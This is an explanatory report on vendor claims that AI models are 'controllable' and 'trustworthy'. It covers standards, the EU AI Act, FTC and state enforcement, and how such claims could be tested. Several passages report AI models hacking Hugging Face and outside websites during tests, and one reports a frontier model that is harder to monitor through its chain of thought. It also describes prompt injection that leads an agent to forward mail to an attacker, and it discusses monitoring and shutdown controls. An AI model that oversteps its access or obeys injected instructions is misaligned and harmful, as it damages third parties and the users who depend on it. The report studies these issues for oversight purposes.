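# Controllability and trustworthiness claims for commercial AI models: what they mean and how they can be checked

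## What are sellers claiming when they call a model controllable or trustworthy?

Companies describe the artificial intelligence (AI) models they sell as controllable and trustworthy. A *model* is a trained neural network, most often a large language model, that takes in text or images and produces text, program code or commands for other software. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI train models, cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent them out, and software companies such as Salesforce build business products on them. *Controllability*, in its broad sense, is the degree to which people can make a system do what they specify, keep it within limits, and stop or correct it. *Trustworthiness* means having the properties that would justify relying on a system for a stated purpose. Standards bodies and legislators have official definitions, but sellers use both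 words more loosely. One vendor may use "control" to mean that a chatbot keeps to the tone a customer asks for, while another may mean that customers can choose a data centre.

In an invented example, a bank wants to automate complaints about card charges. It buys an *agent*, a model connected to software that lets it act as well as answer. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the account, and refunds disputed charges and fees of up to €100 on its own; it passes anything larger to an employee. The vendor describes it as "controllable and trustworthy". The *developer* is whoever trained the underlying model, the *deployer* is the bank, and the *user* is the customer. Companies already sell and run similar systems. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) lists customer-service chatbots among the first uses of its Nova 2 Lite model.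 Anthropic's product page *Claude Enterprise* cites the support assistant that the ride-hailing company Lyft runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

### Model, system and company

The vendor's phrase could describe the model alone, the *system* that the bank's customers use, or the vendor itself. The system is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools, permissions and monitoring.

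Developers make these distinctions themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave, but its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cautions that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product", since memory, monitoring and policy enforcement matter too. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) divides an agent into the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment it runs in, and warns that an overly permissive tool can expose even a well-trained model to attack. Even if the bank's agent used a model that had passed all of its developer's tests, it could still pay out €5,000 if the bank had connected it to a payment tool with no payment limit.

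The inference also fails in the other direction. A payment tool that rejects everything above €100 protects the bank from large single overpayments whatever the model attempts, but it gives no evidence about the model's judgement. The setting also matters, even when the tools stay the same. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), a card describing the intended uses and limits of the release current on 2 December 2025, compares two applications that email meeting summaries, one working from an automatic transcript and the other from participants' typed notes. Because the inputs contain different errors, AWS expects the same model to omit and invent different things in each application, and advises customers to test on their own material.

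A company's record is also separate from its claims about a model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", after one of its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and the company had decided to slow its development of new frontier (most capable) models. "Aligned" roughly means that a model behaves as people intend. The hack mainly concerns how well OpenAI contains the models it is developing, while the slogan describes how one product behaves, so evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

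### Meanings of "controllable"

Sellers often use "controllable", or the related word "steerable", to mean only that the output follows the request. OpenAI promised "a more steerable coding personality" in *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (November 2025). *Steerability* in this sense covers properties such as length, tone and format. The refund agent is steerable if it replies in two polite sentences when the bank asks for them, whether or not it handles the refunds correctly.

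Control also depends on whose instructions take priority. The agent gets instructions from the bank and the customer, on top of the rules its developer trained into the model, and these can conflict, for example when a customer types that the €100 limit does not apply to him. OpenAI resolves such conflicts with a *chain of command* that puts its own rules first, then those of the "developer" (its word for the business that builds on the model, here the deployer), then the user's. Most of the Spec consists of defaults that deployers and users can override, and in March 2026 OpenAI wrote that these defaults "make behavior predictable and controllable at scale". A user who asks for comic insults should generally get them, because the request outranks a default against abuse. The model should refuse to help with a bomb, however, because that is prohibited by a hard rule that neither deployers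 nor users can override. OpenAI says the Spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today" and usually aims up to three months ahead, so a buyer who reads it as a description of the product is assuming more than OpenAI claims.

Sellers of enterprise software tend to mean something more specific, that the system stays within its permissions. This report calls that *scope adherence*: doing only what someone has authorised, with only the tools and targets allowed. Winkelmeyer (2025), in *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script*, promised Salesforce's customers "full control over the agent's behavior when you need it", and named order refunds among the tasks that need it. Agent Script is a language in which the deployer writes rules, conditions and handovers. A compiler turns the script into a structured plan, and Salesforce's engine runs the agent from that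 plan. Winkelmeyer's colleague ben Izzy explains in *Agentforce’s Agent Script* that written instructions of the form "do X, then Y, then Z" work well for general reasoning but become "much harder to trust" when used to enforce a security boundary. However, the deployer has full control only over the scripted part. In Winkelmeyer's example of a weather service, the script fixes where the forecast function gets its location and where its results go, but for much of the rest the model still relies on instructions in ordinary English, such as a request to highlight notable trends.

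For a person watching an agent at work, control means being able to stop or correct it. Anthropic wrote of its programming agent, Claude Code, that "humans can stop Claude whenever they want" (*Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, August 2025). Claude Code also starts with read-only permission and must ask before it changes anything. OpenAI's developer guide to GPT-6 Astra describes "mid-turn steering", which lets a user send a correction while the model is still working. *Interruptibility* in the full sense means that the system stops promptly and leaves a known, recoverable state. If an employee halts the refund agent after it has debited the bank's account but before it has credited the customer's, the agent has stopped but the books are wrong.

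Finally, vendors offer "sovereign" AI to customers and countries that do not want to depend on somebody else's infrastructure. Control here means that the customer decides on versions, data and hosting. The French developer Mistral AI wrote in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (August 2026) that every enterprise and country "must be in control of the models it uses", and offered a choice between processing in Europe and in the United States. The announcement makes an exception for "limited, safeguarded transfers to sub-processors" outside the chosen region. With the data-platform company Cloudera, Mistral AI also promises to run models on machines cut off from outside networks, "while maintaining full control".

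In TechRadar's *Five questions to test whether an AI stack is truly under your control*, the founder of another AI company is sceptical of such language. He argues that a business can download and host a model and still depend on suppliers. He wants the business to prove exactly what it is running, who can change it, and how quickly it can restore the previous state. These are good questions for a bank to ask, but they concern its relationship with its suppliers. A bank could answer them all satisfactorily even if its model gave refunds to whichever customers complained most forcefully.

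AWS is unusual in defining controllability, which its documentation explains as "mechanisms to monitor and steer AI system behavior". That could cover nearly everything above. Under the heading "Controllability" in the Nova 2 Lite card, AWS names the training data and the filters on inputs and outputs as the main levers that "we have", meaning AWS. Customers can train the model further on their own examples, but a model could still meet this definition while giving a bank that rents it little control.

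### Meanings of "trustworthy"

Sellers sometimes use "trustworthy" to cover several properties, as the official definitions do. Anthropic's framework of August 2025 bases trustworthy agents on five principles: human control, alignment with human values, secure interactions, transparency and privacy. Since control is one of the five, on this account the bank's vendor counts it twice by saying "controllable and trustworthy". There is also no obvious way to combine these properties into a single rating that a bank could use, for example when an agent guards its customers' privacy but misstates their rights. Anthropic nonetheless makes a comparative claim in an undated information sheet for businesses, which cites independent research, including a public safety leaderboard, as suggesting that Claude models are "more trustworthy than other leading frontier models". The claim covers models that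 differ in age and training, and a result for one version does not establish it for the next.

In a narrower sense, a system is trustworthy for a particular job if relying on it for that job is justified. The Nova 2 Lite card describes a way to check this, though it calls the property "effectiveness". AWS tells customers to define their use, collect representative inputs, and have skilled people judge each answer. Its sample criteria are that the answer contradicts no facts in the prompt, contains nothing toxic, omits nothing important and reads coherently. The measure is the share of inputs that get an effective answer. AWS also warns customers against relying on the model for professional guidance in medicine, law or finance. A bank might therefore be justified in using it to summarise a customer's complaint, but not in letting it advise the same customer on his debts.

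A model's performance can vary widely with the job. On Tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, OpenAI reported that GPT‑5.1 at its high reasoning setting scored 95.6% on telecoms tasks (with a short additional prompt), 77.9% on retail and 67.0% on airlines. On this benchmark, the upgrade from GPT‑5 raised the airline score from 62.6% but lowered the retail score from 81.1%. None of these scores measures performance on banking tasks.

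Sellers also make claims about their own conduct. On the Claude Enterprise page, Anthropic promises not to train its models on customers' prompts and responses by default, and refers buyers to a "Trust Center" for its certifications, subcontractors and data policies. It describes the product as "the same Claude" with identity management, data controls, audit tools and a contract added, so anything that makes it more acceptable to a bank's lawyers than the version for individuals is outside the model.

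*Trust* differs from all of these because it is something people feel or do. Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) describes features meant to make Salesforce's agents more predictable. If they do, customers will have better grounds for trust. But customers can also come to trust a product that has not changed. Fluent prose can encourage this, and AWS warns that Nova 2 Lite may write "with a degree of confidence that is unwarranted". Habit can also encourage it. Anthropic observes that when an agent repeatedly asks for approval, users sometimes tune the requests out. A bank employee who approves forty refunds without reading them is trusting the agent, but his approvals are no evidence that it deserves trust. Salesforce sells software for managing agents under the slogan "trusted control plane", which blurs the difference between being trusted and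 deserving trust, since "trusted" means only that somebody trusts it.

### When the words conflict

A model that obeys everyone is perfectly steerable but unsafe, because attackers can steer it too. They do this through *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in material that an agent has to read. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing instructions to forward the last ten messages in the inbox to the attacker. If the refund agent follows any instruction in a customer's attachment, the customer can use one to get any refund the agent's tools allow.

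Refusals create the opposite difficulty. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes OpenAI as saying that the launch version of Astra will refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code to demonstrate that attackers could exploit a flaw. This makes the model less controllable for a security engineer with a legitimate need for such code, but more controllable for OpenAI, whose rule it is following. AWS has compromised on some older models. Its *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced that customers with approved uses could adjust moderation on Nova Lite and Nova Pro, but that AWS would keep "essential, non-configurable controls", for instance to protect children. A claim that a model is controllable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who controls what, and against whose wishes.

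Control can also make a model less useful. Anthropic points out that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that made it worth having. In the remarks that Tech Brew reported, Sabastian Niles, Salesforce's president and chief legal officer, said that a company that tries to eliminate a model's false statements completely may lose creativity. That loss seems minor for a refund agent but may matter for one that writes advertisements.

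### Controllability instead of trustworthiness

*Controllable AI* (Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing trustworthiness with controllability as the goal. It argues that complex systems cannot meet some of the usual requirements for trustworthy AI in real use, especially explainability, and that competition will lead companies to deploy powerful opaque systems regardless. Designers should therefore assume that no AI system is trustworthy, and build in ways to detect malfunction and regain control. Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger later reduced the idea to two requirements, which are controls that detect when a system strays too far from its target behaviour and methods for recalibrating it or shutting it down. They point out that people can seldom explain their own decisions either. Institutions mostly check whether a person's decisions turn out right, and step in when they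 don't. *Controllable AI* uses the same reasoning to reject giving up ten percentage points of a cancer detector's accuracy to make it explainable.

The techniques they list are easy to apply to the refund agent. A sanity check flags any refund larger than the original charge. The bank trains a second, simpler model on different data to estimate what a complaint of this kind normally costs and flag outliers. A rule blocks every payment above €100, whatever the agent has decided. If the bank switches the agent off, employees take over using a form. Most of this is ordinary software, and none of it requires knowing why the network approved a particular refund.

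The scheme shifts the burden of trust to the detector, which catches only the kinds of failure that somebody foresaw. The checks easily catch a refund of €5,000, but they miss €80 paid to a fraudster with a plausible story, or a polite false statement about a customer's rights. Catching those would take some insight into how the model reached its answer, which may be getting harder to obtain. Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Kieseberg and his co-authors concede that a hidden shutdown mechanism, one of their suggestions for military systems, directly violates the security that trustworthy AI demands. They also leave the question of how to assess and certify controllability to future research, so in 2023 controllability had no more certification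 behind it than trustworthiness, the term it was meant to replace.

The objection narrows the proposal but does not refute it. Controllability is the more attainable aim when an action has a clear limit and the bank can reverse it. The bank can test a payment ceiling, for example, long before it could establish that the agent has good judgement. But for what the agent tells customers, detecting a failure is about as hard as knowing the right answer, so the bank must again ask whether the agent deserves to be relied on.

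## What do standards and laws hold a seller to?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define controllability and trustworthiness in an international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for the ISO/IEC committee on AI, reproduces the definitions. Controllability is the property that "allows a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning". Trustworthiness is the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way".

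The first definition covers much less than sellers usually mean by "controllable". It concerns only intervention, so a refund agent that rambles when the bank asks for two sentences, or exceeds its permissions, still counts as controllable if somebody can step in. The definition does not limit how long stepping in may take or require a person to do it. A separate program that blocks refunds above €100 would arguably qualify as an "external agent".

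The strictest requirement in the second definition is that expectations be met in a "verifiable" way. If the bank has no way to check the agent's refund decisions, the agent is not trustworthy in the ISO sense, even if every decision is right. The definition puts almost no limit on what the expectations can be. Its notes list twelve example characteristics, from reliability to usability, and which of these apply depends on the context. Under the notes, organisations as well as products can be called trustworthy, so the vendor's slogan is still ambiguous under the standard.

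ISO notes that verification only gives assurance that a product conforms to its specification. If the bank's specification doesn't cover repeat claims, a fully verified agent can refund the same customer every week. ISO's definition of robustness, by contrast, is too broad to test fully, because it requires maintaining performance "under any circumstances" and a tester can try only some of them.

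### Four official vocabularies

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25059 (2023), defines a quality model for AI systems that splits control into two characteristics. *User controllability*, listed under usability, is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in time. *Intervenability*, listed under security, is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. The bank needs both, because an employee correcting a single refund is a user, while the technician who shuts the agent down during a fraud attack is an operator.

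In the United States, the usual reference is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Following it is voluntary. NIST mentions the ability to shut down or modify a misbehaving system when it explains "safe", one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, but it does not list control as a separate characteristic. NIST also warns that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, which is a good reason to distrust a single averaged score.

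The European Union's counterpart is *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. The first of its seven requirements is human agency and oversight, so it treats control as part of trustworthiness. The group describes three forms of oversight. In the bank's case, an employee could approve every refund, an employee could watch the agent and step in when necessary, or management could decide when to use the agent at all. A vendor could truthfully advertise "human oversight" with any of the three, though they give the bank very different protection.

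| Document | Place of control | Contents of trustworthiness or quality | Metric or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Controllability: a person or other external agent can intervene | Meeting stakeholders' expectations verifiably; twelve example characteristics | Neither |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | User controllability; intervenability | A software quality model, with additions for AI such as robustness, transparency, adaptability and mitigation of societal and ethical risks | No pass mark; the user sets the requirements |
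| NIST framework | Part of "safe" | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed | Neither; the organisation chooses its measures and its tolerance for risk |
| EU expert group's guidelines | Human agency and oversight | Human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability | Neither; a list of questions for self-assessment |

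None of the four documents sets a numerical threshold that a product must meet. That was partly deliberate, as ISO/IEC (2020) had excluded specifying levels of trustworthiness from the scope of technical report 24028, its earlier overview of trustworthiness.

TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), which the European Defence Agency hosts, is an attempt to attach a metric to each property. Some were easy. For availability the group gives a formula, in which MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery:

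Availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

An agent that runs for an average of 990 hours before it fails and takes 10 hours to restore has an availability of 99%. The group wrote "None" for observability, autonomy and sovereignty. For controllability, it refers the reader to the report that excludes levels of trustworthiness and to ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which offers "a basic framework" for handing control between a system and a person. Neither document sets a required level of control.

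*Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, explains why some properties are hard to measure. Universally agreed metrics exist for many aspects of accuracy and performance. Explainability and similar properties are newer, and they depend on the person using the system. For example, two clinicians can disagree about whether the same explanation of a diagnosis is sound. The diagnosis itself is either right or wrong, so a laboratory can score it much more easily.

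A vendor can truthfully advertise that it "follows the NIST framework" without having met any particular error rate, because the framework sets none. A certificate for a company's management system is evidence about how the company works, so a bank should not read it as a score for the refund agent.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns some of this vocabulary into law, but only for *high-risk* systems. These include systems for uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness or screening job applicants, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. Refunding card charges is not on the list, but if the bank used the same model to decide who gets a loan, that system would be high-risk. Because the classification depends on the use, a developer cannot classify a model once for all its uses.

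Article 14 deals with human oversight. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
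- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This is a fuller account of control than ISO's. The last item comes close to interruptibility, because it requires a safe state as well as a halt. The item on automation bias applies to the employee who approves forty refunds without reading them. But the Article sets no time limit for stopping the system and no test of whether an overseer is effective. It gives a firm number only for remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

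Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The Act does not set that level, but it requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. This may be the most useful requirement in either Article for a buyer, because it makes the seller state something factual that others can check. Robustness here means resilience to errors and faults, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other software. The Article also lists several security attacks, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to make the model fail. Prompt injection is arguably an attack of the second kind, although the Act does not use the term.

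Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The bank, as deployer, must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It can become a provider, for instance by turning a general-purpose product into a credit-scoring system. A company that only supplies the general-purpose model has separate duties under the Act, and Articles 14 and 15 do not apply to the model on its own.

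None of this is enforceable yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until the relevant date, a seller who advertises compliance with Article 14 is describing its preparations for the rules.

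Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. The Act leaves the detail to *harmonised standards*, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once a standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system that meets it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. The two bodies are preparing a trustworthiness framework in two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. They missed their original target of spring 2025, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. At the end of 2025 both parts were still drafts, so providers had no official benchmark for an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

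### Praise and factual claims

Consumer-protection law already applies, even without a definition of trustworthiness. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

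Sellers are usually not liable for vague praise. Lawyers call it *puffery*, meaning exaggeration or opinion that no reasonable buyer takes as a statement of fact. In 2000, a US federal appeals court ruled on the pizza chain Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", which its rival Pizza Hut had challenged. The court held that the slogan was puffery on its own but became a misleading factual claim once Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing specific sauces and doughs. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not shown that the claim influenced buyers.

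Under the FTC's 1984 policy on substantiation, a seller must have a reasonable basis for any objective advertising claim, express or implied, before making it. A seller who guesses a figure breaks this rule even if the figure later turns out to be correct. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the type of product, the consequences if the claim is false, and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement mentions tests or studies, the seller must have at least the support the advertisement describes.

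Under these rules, "controllable and trustworthy" on the front of the vendor's brochure is probably puffery. "Never pays more than €100 without an employee's approval" is a factual claim, which a single larger payment without approval would refute. Anthropic's statement that independent research suggests its models are "more trustworthy than other leading frontier models" looks closer to a factual claim, because it makes a comparison and points to evidence. A regulator could ask whether the research supports it. OpenAI's "most intelligent and aligned model in the world" is harder to classify. Superlatives often count as puffery, but a court might treat this one as a factual claim if benchmark scores appeared beside it.

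Similarly, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 permits exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally but lets authorities demand evidence for factual claims. It protects only consumers, so a bank buying software would have to rely on its contract or on the separate, more limited rules about misleading advertising to businesses.

### Pieces, IntelliVision and Workado

Texas brought an early case about the reliability of generative AI. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a product that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. At least four major Texas hospitals were supplying the company with patient data. After investigating, the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that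 the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals.

The claim would take a great deal of evidence to support. Even if reviewers found no severe hallucinations, they would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries to say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. They would also need to agree on which errors are severe, since a narrower definition lowers the rate without any change to the product.

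The September 2024 settlement addresses that weakness. When Pieces advertises such a metric, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the number, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the findings. It must also warn customers about known harmful uses. The terms last five years and include no fine. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The case is better evidence of what a regulator will ask for than of how often the product was wrong, because no court ruled on the figure.

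In December 2024 the FTC acted against IntelliVision over claims about its facial-recognition software. The company had claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and worked with "zero gender or racial bias". In NIST's tests, its algorithms were not among the hundred best, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the complaint, the training images came from about 100,000 people, and the company had generated variants of those images. The FTC also alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that nobody could fool the software with a photograph.

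"Zero bias" was the easiest of these claims to refute, because any measurable difference between groups contradicts it. Claiming "less bias than last year's version" would have been much safer. The FTC's order, made final in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across groups, and requires competent and reliable testing to support such claims. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

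Workado sold a detector meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude (Federal Register, 2025). The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, and that it was 53% accurate in independent testing on general-purpose content. Chris Mufarrige, head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, said the product did "no better than a coin toss", as quoted in Crowell &amp; Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*.

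The two percentages come from different material, so the complaint does not establish how well the detector did on academic essays. The FTC objected to Workado applying a result from one kind of text to all kinds, and any seller who presents a benchmark score as a measure of performance on a customer's own work takes the same risk. The FTC also alleged that Workado lacked adequate support for the figure when it published it. The final order bars the company from making claims about how effective its detectors are unless it has competent and reliable evidence "at the time" of the claim. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement, according to the FTC. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, dates the final order to 28 August 2025. Workado, too, settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

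All three cases ended in agreements, which bind only the company that signed them and set no precedent. The FTC's two orders carried no fine, though a company that later violates such an order faces a civil penalty, which in 2025 could reach $53,088 per violation. The cases are useful in practice because they show that numerical and absolute claims attract regulators.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI laboratories

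The FTC continued this line of enforcement after the change of administration in January 2025, bringing its case against Workado under the new leadership. In December 2025, however, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, citing the administration's policy of removing burdens on AI. The complaint against Rytr had concerned what customers might do with the tool. The two decisions suggest that the FTC had become more reluctant to punish a company for a tool that others could misuse, but still pursued false claims about a product.

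On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed a broad inquiry that included Anthropic and OpenAI. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior official confirmed the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, but it quotes no charge against either company. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the FTC began the inquiry in the summer. The inquiry followed several incidents in which models had broken into outside websites during tests.

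On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages. The agency asked for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Its lawyers could then compare what a company told customers about control with the company's own records. Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them.

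Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) noted that the FTC had announced no formal action against either company by early November. OpenAI said that safety remained a priority and that it would work constructively with the agency. Anthropic, which had just filed to sell shares to the public, warned investors in the filing that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Neither company conceded in these statements that a claim was misleading.

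The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that logs from the incidents showed systems following the instructions they had received rather than acting on their own, and that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that he also suggested developers should be liable when agents they have instructed in a cybersecurity test go on to hack someone. If he is right about the logs, a developer could not excuse such a hack by calling the model uncontrollable. But his theory concerns responsibility for damage, and the marketing materials bear on the separate question of whether anybody misled a customer.

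### Lawsuits over "safe"

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC by suing. Florida was the first to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while hiding serious risks, and of "falsely assuring users it was safe". The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

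On 14 October eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege the company promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. The states cite dangerous medical advice, reinforcement of delusions and encouragement of self-harm. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* adds that several of the complaints focus on marketing for children under 13.

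"Safe" on its own could be as vague as "trustworthy", and OpenAI may well argue that no adult takes it to mean free of all risk. The states have a stronger argument if they focus on the audience, because a parent who reads that a chatbot is suitable for a twelve-year-old receives something close to a factual assurance about a particular use. Evidence about conversations with children can support or contradict that assurance.

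OpenAI has not publicly conceded the claims. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that no system is perfect, and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. In the Florida matter, which also involves a shooting at a university, the company has denied that its products are connected to the allegations. No court had established any of the states' allegations by mid-October, as Geo News reported in *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

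Proof will also depend on which version of the product the states' claims concern. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* reports that many of the incidents in Florida's complaint involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI says it retired in February 2026 and replaced with models that have better safeguards. If so, the GPT-4o conversations may show that an assurance was false when OpenAI gave it, but they are weak evidence about the ChatGPT on sale now. Because the product was called ChatGPT throughout, a seller or a plaintiff can easily apply a conclusion about one model to another.

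Alabama's attorney general is investigating OpenAI under the state's deceptive-practices law, after two of its models hacked Hugging Face. A coalition of states had demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hack until it could show that it ran them in a "controlled and responsible way", according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The eight states that sued in October go further and are asking the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted that request would need a way to decide whether OpenAI had complied, but neither the standards nor the AI Act supplies a test.

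## How does a vague claim become one that a test can refute?

Nobody can observe controllability or trustworthiness directly. To test a claim about either, someone has to choose something observable to stand for it, a way to measure that, and a result that would count as failure. Social scientists call this *operationalisation* and have long used it to study intelligence, political ideology and other properties they can't observe directly. For the bank's refund agent, it requires decisions about seven things: the property, the system, the conditions, the measure, the threshold, the confidence, and the events after which the claim is no longer valid.

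### Seven decisions

The property must be narrow enough that two people watching the same run will agree on the verdict. They could disagree about whether an agent "handles refunds reliably", but they will mostly agree on whether it "makes no wrong refunds" if the vendor defines a wrong refund as a payment that the bank's written policy does not allow, that is for the wrong amount, or that goes to the wrong account. The bank should also count the valid refund requests that the agent turns down, because an agent that refuses every request makes no wrong refunds. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, recommends settling such definitions before testing and stating what they leave out.

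The vendor must also identify the exact system, including the model version and settings such as *temperature*, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature to get steadier scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this unless the lower setting is the one under study, because lowering the temperature changes the model's behaviour.

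The conditions are the requests that the claim covers. A vendor who tests 300 complaints can report how the agent did on those 300, or estimate how it would do on all complaints of that sort. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls these benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Generalised accuracy is less certain because the estimate depends on which complaints were sampled. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly on the wider population. The bank cares about next month's complaints, so it needs an estimate of generalised accuracy based on a random sample.

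*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, not just the final result. If an agent refunds a customer twice and then reverses one payment, the final balance is right, but the bank would still want to know about the duplicate refund.

The bank can work out its threshold from how much it is willing to lose. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a day and no refund exceeds €100, a failure rate of 1% could cost up to €10,000 a day. If the bank is willing to lose only €1,000 a day, it needs a rate below 0.1%.

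Some assessment schemes instead set thresholds for the developer's conduct. *Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI*, by Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, proposes that an assessor choose a property and checks for it from a catalogue, collect evidence and reach a verdict. Its example is a system that outlines tumours in medical scans. The system passes one check if its training data include scans from at least three scanner manufacturers' machines, and another if the developers compared their model with a suitable alternative, whatever the result. Such checks can reveal careless work, but a system could pass both and still miss tumours.

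The confidence level describes how often the method gives a wrong result. At 95%, an agent whose true failure rate equals the threshold will pass by luck at most one time in twenty.

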